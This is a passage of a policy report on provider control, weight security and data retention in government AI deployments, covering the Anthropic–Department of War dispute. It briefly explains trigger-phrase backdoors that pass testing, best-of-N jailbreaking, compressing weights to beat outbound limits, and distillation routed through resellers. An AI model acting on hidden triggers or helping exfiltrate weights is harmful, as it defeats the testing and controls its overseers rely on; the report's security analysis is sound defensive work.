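| Seeing use | Provider and agency | Agency and host; the provider only if the contract lets its cleared staff in | Agency | The user; others see only what the agreed software releases |
| Altering a running model | Provider | Host and agency | Agency, within the terms of its licence | Whoever controls the keys and the list of approved software |
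| Shaping the next version | Provider | Provider | Provider; the agency too, if it retrains its copy | Provider |
| Ending supply | Provider, at once | Provider can withhold new models; the host can stop the service | Provider can withhold new models, and may be able to end the licence | Provider can withhold new models, and also the key to the present one if it runs the key server |

Where a model runs has little effect on the provider's power to shape the next version. If an agency moves a closed model onto its own machines, the provider can no longer see the prompts or change the running copy, but it still trains the successor. Only an agency that uses an open model and does its own training can avoid depending on the provider for the next version. Hardware enclaves can add to a provider's power, because a provider that controls the key server can shut the model off, which it could not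 do with an ordinary copy.

Contracts can also change who holds which powers. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement lets it run and update classifiers on a classified service, so on paper it has a power over a running classified system that Anthropic never had. The best evidence on all four powers comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, because both sides had to defend their technical claims in court.

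### What the department feared

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, after the company had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to an undisputed account in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it.

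Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the second would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

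Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

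A four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons. Among them were the risks of backdoors and mid-operation interference, described earlier, and of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The department later told the California court that, whatever its contract allowed, Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model before delivery to suit the company's moral and policy judgments.

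Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. This was the department's best practical argument, because an officer who has to call a company during an operation is waiting for its permission, even if the company means the call as a concession. But the officer would have had to call only about a use that the contract otherwise prohibited, so the offer gave the department more freedom than the contract's terms alone did.

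The rest of the memorandum was about trust. Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during private negotiations. He also complained that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, the January raid on Venezuela.

### What Anthropic could actually do

Anthropic answered that it had no way to do most of what Michael described. A deployed Claude model is static, so it does not learn from use or take in new data. Anthropic told the California court that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" such a model, and said the government itself tests each replacement. By the time Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed.

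On classified networks, then, Anthropic could neither see how its model was used nor alter it while it was running. The finding also resolves the warning about drift, because although a static model can become less useful as the world changes, new data can degrade it only if somebody installs a new version.

Lin also found little support for the claim that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. There was no evidence that it had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The complaint about Venezuela rested on a remark that one unnamed executive made to a contractor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

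The department's conduct also made its distrust hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic was discussing with several agencies how to use Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports cited by the court said that NASA had begun deploying it, as had the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a danger to its systems.

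Anthropic could still shape the next version of the model, and the department feared that the company might secretly alter it before delivery. The fear had some basis, because a developer could train a model to behave well in tests but differently when a certain phrase appears, and testers might never try that phrase. However, any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. To single out Anthropic, the department needed a reason to think the company would deceive it. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not permit, which is weak evidence that it intended to cheat.

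### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two similar statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Differences between the statutes determined much of the outcome.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
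| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of harm, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Notice | The secretary must notify congressional committees | The agency must let the supplier respond, but can delay this in an emergency |
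| Which court reviewed it | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |

Both laws require the official to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Ruling on the designation under section 3252, Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Congress wrote that law with hostile outsiders in mind, and the department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's order to contractors went further than section 3252 allowed, because the statute does not let the secretary cut a company off from all business with them.

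The government had already narrowed its position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal update from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department said the designation would not prevent contractors from using Claude for other customers. Under a general licence, a contractor could also use Claude to write software for one of the Department of War's national security systems. That exception is strange if the department feared hidden sabotage, because a malicious model could do serious harm through the code it wrote.

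The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable".

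The majority relied on Anthropic's power to shape Claude in training, so it did not need to find that the company could reach a model already in use. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model. For example, according to the opinion, it has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. When Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, the majority replied that the company shapes every new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

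The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but said they were no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It read the definition to mean that a company can "manipulate" a product by openly training it to refuse. The majority also gave weight to the argument over Venezuela, which in its view had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

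The rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed copy, and the majority held that this did not matter because the department would need new copies. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The majority was right that a department using Claude depends on what Anthropic trains next, because a frozen copy would be outdated within months. But this doesn't quite apply to the dispute that led to the designation. The two bans Anthropic would not drop were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic might have trained them into a later version, but the department could have tested that version and declined to install it.

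The reasoning also applies to every other supplier of closed models. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has said publicly that it would not give the department models without safety training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" more narrowly. Henderson thought the word covered only deliberate subversion and deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on a product's use, because in the statute it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

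The requirement to consider less intrusive measures ought to limit this power. The department could have let the contract lapse, or kept the tested version of Claude while it moved to another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a move. Lin found nothing in the department's records about which alternatives it had considered. The majority was satisfied that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each main contractor used Claude. If that choice meets the requirement, the requirement will rarely stop an official who wants to act quickly.

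The two courts disagree more directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its campaigning on AI safety. Lin concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. The same restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. The government had also told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights, so accepting the term would not have removed that fear.

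### Where the case stands

The designation under section 4713 has stayed in force throughout. It prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the supply of AI during a war, as MeriTalk reported.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

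As of 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and even a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a different result. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

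### How fast the government could leave

The February order also happened to show how long agencies take to stop using a model. Most of the civilian agencies named in Lin's ruling cut off Claude by blocking or disabling access, which suggests they had been using it as a service over a network.

| Agency | What it did | Time after the order of 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies | Same day |
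| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude | 4 days |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems | Within 7 days |
| Department of War | Moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, by an official's estimate | 195 days |

Switching a service off is much easier than replacing it. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was already disabling Claude while still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". One company with a Food and Drug Administration contract switched to a competitor's model. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products because Anthropic's technology was built into them. An agency that reported removing Claude without trouble in four days may have spent the spring repairing the work that depended on it.

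The military figure is not directly comparable. Trump's order gave the department six months, and a memorandum from its chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, so the department did not have to finish in a week. Officials also had to keep intelligence and planning tools running during the war with Iran. Still, the official gave the 90 per cent estimate on 10 September, after both periods had ended, and the remaining work may well have been the hardest to move. Lin's March order had suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives, but it left the department free to change suppliers, and the other designation still applied.

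In all these cases the customer was leaving the provider. No frontier company is publicly known to have cut off the American government, but the February order still shows what a cut-off would do under each arrangement. If Anthropic had closed its hosted accounts, Treasury would have lost Claude at once, without a week to prepare. On the classified networks, the department went on using Claude for months after publicly breaking with Anthropic, and nothing in Lin's findings suggests that the company interfered. The existing copy could keep running without Anthropic's goodwill, but the department evidently still wanted the company's help. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

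Governments can also regain hosted access quickly. After Lin's March order, the administration removed the labels the order covered and took steps to let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), which was scathing about the decision. It is unclear whether government users also lost access. An order to one company was enough to take both models offline, whereas shutting down copies on separate networks would have required the cooperation of whoever ran them. A foreign government that relies on an American company's hosted model therefore depends on the US government as well as the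 company.

### A useful check or an unacceptable veto

Even if people agreed about the technology, they would disagree about whether a provider should be able to refuse. Hegseth argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but cannot remove Amodei. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. It is unclear exactly what a phrase such as "mass surveillance" covers, and a company could insist on its own reading at a critical moment.

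Amodei replied with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. This supports a warning, and perhaps a refusal to accept liability, but a government might reasonably decide to take the risk itself. The argument also no longer applies once the model is reliable enough.

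The other argument, which Amodei made to the department, is that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. An agency that lawfully holds millions of location records could never have hired enough people to study them all, but a model could do it in a few days. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law was adequate only because analysts were scarce. This argument gives a company a reason to refuse even when its model works perfectly, so it conflicts more sharply with Hegseth's view.

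In a brief to the California court, the free-speech organisation FIRE (2026) and its allies argued that building a refusal into a model is a form of expression, so the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. On this view, the government may decline to buy a model that refuses requests, but it may not punish the company for making one.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department "may choose its contractors", and Amodei had publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor. Much of the remaining dispute is about the consequences of refusing. Anthropic feared that if the section 3252 designation and the related bans stood, it would lose between half and all of its department-related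 revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. Over a hundred business customers asked whether it was still safe to deal with the company. A firm facing losses on that scale might drop a restriction it believed was right.

A provider's right to refuse also matters less when it has competitors. When Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings, Anthropic's terms could block a particular use until the department found a replacement, which is close to the veto that Hegseth described. Now that eight other companies have agreed to supply AI for those networks, one company's refusal would delay the department a little and perhaps leave it with a somewhat worse model.

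For the same reason, a single company is a poor safeguard against abuse, because an agency that wants to do something dangerous can ask another supplier. Refusals would protect the public better if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, but the department would then have no closed model to use instead, and Hegseth's objection would be strongest. Congress could reduce the conflict by limiting bulk surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the worst cases, and companies would have less reason to set their own limits.

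## How each arrangement changes the risk of theft

Contract terms have no effect on someone who steals a model's weights, and people disagree about which arrangement makes theft least likely. A classified data centre has guards, cleared staff and no internet connection, whereas a provider's public service has to accept text from millions of strangers. But a provider that delivers a copy to the government also keeps the original, which gives a thief two targets. The host, the integrator and the agency all employ people who work near the government's copy.

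### RAND's five security levels

The usual terms for discussing weight theft come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It also defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should keep out. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

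| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
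| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for weights in production use; eight layers |

RAND's work gives reasons both for and against relying on a provider's servers. One of the 38 attack methods it lists is to look for an additional, less secure copy of the model, which can undo otherwise comprehensive security. But RAND also judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system, such as a provider's servers, from a determined and capable state.

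These levels don't correspond neatly to the Defense Department's Impact Levels, which grade the sensitivity of the data a cloud may hold. RAND's SL4 measures include compliance with FedRAMP High, and its SL5 measures include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, but each is one of many measures at its level. A site approved to hold Secret documents may therefore still not meet SL4 for storing weights.

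RAND's specialists agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Giving a government its own copy makes it harder to keep that number small, because people have to maintain the machines there too. Restrictive software helps, since a technician can keep a model running without permission to read its files.

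### How far the companies have got

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

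A company's most sensitive models would sit on an air-gapped network. Machines that can read the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and with no direct network link to another. Nobody would work alone in an enclave. Hardware would cap the data leaving it, and staff would move anything larger on encrypted drives.

This design is much like a classified site built by a company, but its main purpose is to protect a company that uses its own models to automate AI research. A public API could not run on a network with no outside connections, but a classified network could come closer to the design and still serve its users, which is an advantage for the highest-risk models. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its employees well enough without government involvement.

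In 2025 Anthropic introduced security measures aimed at non-state attackers, including limits on outbound bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Its August 2026 risk report still did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of undisclosed software flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic added that no frontier developer had that level of protection. In RAND's terms, this puts Anthropic at roughly SL3.

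Outsiders cannot fully check even this claim, because the report redacts the caveats on six of the ten controls it lists for the weights. In an earlier version of the promise, Anthropic undertook to resist corporate espionage. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this had to include resisting espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The same problem arises on a classified network if the host also develops models.

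Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect as it rents computers from more companies with uneven security and as AI makes attackers more skilled. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic evidently did not think its existing security was good enough for the next model.

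Government sites also have security failures. RAND includes several American intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. Schulte had worked in the kind of guarded building that supporters of classified deployment have in mind.

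If the government is better at security, it can also help the provider protect the weights without taking a copy of them. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to data centres that hold frontier weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

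### What five copies do to the odds

No public figures exist for how often thieves succeed against sites like these, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose five sites each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five copies stay safe is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 4.9 per cent. One theft is enough for the provider to lose control of the weights, because it cannot recall a stolen copy.

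The sites would probably not be independent, since they might use the same processors, the same program to load the weights, and the same maintenance contractor. If any flaw that exposed one site exposed all five, the chance of at least one theft would be only 1 per cent. Dependence between the sites cannot by itself raise that chance above 5 per cent, the sum of the sites' separate chances.

A shared flaw should worry a provider more, because it can make the 1 per cent estimate wrong at every site at once. If a bug in the loading program raised the chance of theft at each site to 5 per cent, and thieves still had to break into each one separately, the chance of a theft from at least one site would be about 23 per cent. Attackers also learn from each attempt and look for the weakest site.

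The security of each new site matters more than the number of sites. If the provider's own servers have a 1 per cent chance of theft and a very well guarded classified site has a 0.1 per cent chance, delivering a copy to that site raises the total risk to about 1.1 per cent. Delivering it instead to an agency with a 5 per cent chance would raise the total to about 6 per cent. Even the best classified site cannot bring the total below 1 per cent while the provider's original can still be stolen.

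A model that only the government uses is an exception, because the provider could keep its own copy offline. The classified site would then replace a more exposed server instead of adding to it. The loss from a theft also shrinks as the copy ages. If Los Alamos still has the version of o3 that OpenAI delivered in 2025, a thief would gain little from it now, because better open models are free to download.

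### Two terabytes at ten gigabytes a day

A model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces, so a host can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and hardware lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to send them all.

Ten gigabytes can still hold more than 1.5 billion words of plain text, and the analyst's answer about the port report would be a few kilobytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes much tighter limits, because text compresses well, which weights usually don't. In that design, the most capable model would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

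RAND's specialists had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary users. One reason for doubt is that a thief can compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies compress models only as far as they can without slowing them down. A thief can compress them much further and repair the damage afterwards with extra training.

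Brown and colleagues sorted a model's weights into groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and then compressed the remaining errors the same way. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, compared with the usual 16, and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent.

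The paper also calculates how compression changes a thief's odds. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs *T* days has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> chance of finishing unnoticed. The table applies this formula to the two-terabyte model, assuming a 1 per cent daily chance of detection.

| Compression | Data to send | Days at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
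|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 gigabytes | 200 | 13% |
| 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 12.5 | 88% |
| 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 2 | 98% |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues fully tested their method only on small models. They found signs that larger models compress better, but did not show that a large model still works after a hundredfold reduction. A provider may also have already compressed its model to eight or four bits per weight for everyday use, so a thief would gain less from further compression. Even so, a host that wants 200 days of protection should probably base its limit on the size of the compressed file and set it well under one gigabyte a day.

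An outbound limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A thief with access to all five sites could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in 40 days. A thief who had already intercepted the encrypted files during delivery would need to steal only the key, which is usually 32 bytes long. The limit also doesn't protect the provider's methods, which employees can remember. RAND concluded in a later report on this problem that such know-how is far harder to contain than weights.

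### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. This involves sending the model large numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately. Distilling someone else's model through its API is a separate risk from weight theft, because the attacker uses the same connection as any paying customer.

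In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

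Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those dates cannot be right as printed, because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used the two American models for later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download.

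The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but describe it as the core of the six companies' strategy rather than a supplement. That may overstate its role, because a company that distils still needs its own engineers and computers. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries alone usually perform significantly worse than the original.

Providers have begun to make their answers less useful for training copies of their models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the model writes between tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, these steps clearly reduced how much a copy gained in coding and cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

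The risk of distillation is a weak reason to move government work off the API, because rivals use commercial accounts, which will exist wherever the government runs its copy. The risk matters more for a model that the provider has not released to the public, since only a few customers can get its answers. On a classified network, a rival would need a spy with an account and a way to smuggle out thousands of answers.

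Defences against distillation could cause trouble for an agency that uses the API. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected distillers. An agency that opened an account and fed in a million documents on the first day might look like a distiller. It should arrange for the provider to recognise its account, or it could receive worse answers without knowing.

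### Two lapses in Anthropic's access controls

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained an API key, ai.rud.is reports. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not get any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An intruder with a stolen key loses access once the provider cancels it, but could keep using a stolen copy of the weights.

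### Who could steal the weights under each arrangement

The table refers to the copy of the model that answers the agency's prompts. In every arrangement, outside hackers and the provider's own staff may also be able to attack the provider's original.

| Arrangement | Outside hacker | Provider insider | Government insider | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted API | Can attack from the internet, or distil the model | The main danger | Can misuse an account but cannot reach the weights | Has to get into a commercial data centre |
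| Classified network | Has to cross the air gap or tamper with a delivery | Little access, unless the provider sends cleared engineers | Administrators may be able to copy the weights | Foreign state has to enter a guarded site; the host government can order its staff to copy the weights |
| Government-held copy | Depends on the agency's own security | Little access after delivery | The main danger | As on a classified network, except that the host government already has the files |
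| Hardware enclave | Gets only encrypted files, unless the software has a flaw | Dangerous if the insider controls the keys | Ordinary administrator access is not enough | Can defeat the protection on current chips |

One well-run classified site adds little risk of theft by foreign hackers, because the provider's public servers would usually be an easier target and would hold the same weights or newer ones. The risk is greater when many agencies keep their own copies, because some will have fewer security staff than Los Alamos and a thief needs to breach only one. Agencies could reduce this risk by sharing a few classified sites.

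Government employees can't copy weights that never leave the provider, so each delivery of weights to a government adds the risk of insider theft. Background checks reduce that risk, but Joshua Schulte, who leaked the CIA's hacking tools, had passed them. Enclaves are most useful against insiders, since they stop an administrator who has a password but neither the equipment nor the time to attack the processor.

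No arrangement gives the provider strong protection from the government that hosts the copy. Keeping the weights on the provider's own servers is the best defence, though it is weaker if those servers are in that government's country. RAND warned that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services are known to run operations domestically. A provider that supplies a government it only partly trusts can limit the damage by sending a model whose theft would do little harm, such as one only slightly better than open models.

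## What happens to sensitive prompts and outputs

An agency's secrets can leak even if nobody steals the model, because one prompt may leave copies in a file store, a search index, a processor's memory and a log, and different people may be able to read each copy. The output also needs protection, sometimes more than any of the inputs.

### From the prompt to the log

Suppose the analyst does the public half of the port task on an unclassified hosted service and uploads 300 newspaper stories, company filings and office records. The service stores and indexes the files, and sends the best-matching passages to the model with each question. The processors may keep some intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them if the next question concerns the same documents, which is called prompt caching. The answer goes to the analyst, and a copy of the whole exchange may go to a log.

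OpenAI sets a different period for each copy in the rules for its general API.

| Copy | Default period | With "zero data retention" |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | The logs leave out the customer's content |
| Responses saved so that a conversation can continue | At least 30 days on the main endpoint | Not saved |
| Cached calculations, encrypted, on the GPU machine | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
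| Uploaded files and search indexes | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention. Even with approval, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw the option for a particular model after giving the customer written notice. If the analyst's software sends data to another company's tool, that company's rules apply to that data.

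According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the company does not train models on data from customers of its government edition, and it follows the retention policies of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* adds that qualifying customers can set how long the company keeps their data and hold their own encryption keys. The government edition's web search uses pages OpenAI has already saved, so a search for an obscure ship need not alert the operator of a website that mentions it.

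People may still read a prompt that the provider has promised not to train on. An agency's administrators, for example, can retrieve logs from its ChatGPT workspace through a compliance system OpenAI provides, so a colleague may see an analyst's questions even if nobody at OpenAI does.

The rules on how long prompts and outputs are kept, and who can read them, also depend on which version an agency buys. OpenAI runs the FedRAMP edition itself, and that edition is approved only up to the Moderate baseline. Amazon's government cloud offers OpenAI's models up to Impact Level 5. Agencies install and manage a third product, ChatGPT Gov, in their own accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

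The table below shows who could read prompts and outputs at each step. Contracts can restrict access further, but most of the terms for classified services are not public.

| Step | Provider-hosted API | Classified network | Government-held copy | Hardware enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, retrieved documents and temporary memory | The agency; possibly administrators at the provider or cloud company | The agency; possibly the host's cleared administrators | The agency's users and administrators | The user and the software inside the enclave |
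| Output | The same people | The same people | The same people | The user and the software inside the enclave |
| Logs | The provider, unless the terms exclude content; the agency | The agency and host; the provider only if the contract admits its cleared staff | The agency | Whoever receives what the agreed software releases |
| Human review | The provider's reviewers, unless the terms exclude it | Cleared government or contractor staff | The agency's staff | The agency's staff, if it keeps a readable copy |
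| Training | Not the provider, under OpenAI's government terms | Only with the agency's agreement | The agency, if its licence allows | Only if the agreed software includes it |

### Keeping records or keeping none

If a service deletes prompts and outputs after answering, an intruder can't later steal them and a court can't order the provider to hand them over. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argued for this because customers with health data, financial records and business plans may have security obligations that don't let a provider keep copies. An intelligence agency has a stronger reason to want deletion, because a month of an analyst's questions would show a foreign intelligence service which ports, ships and dates the United States cares about.

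In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect this pattern. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

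A thief using the analyst's stolen password is also hard to catch from single requests, because each question might be reasonable even if they ask 400 of them in one night. And if the analyst's own request fails to turn up a newspaper story that used the port's old name, an investigator needs a record of which passages the software gave the model to tell whether the search or the model was at fault.

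By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do so. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. These commercial terms do not mention Claude Gov or classified work.

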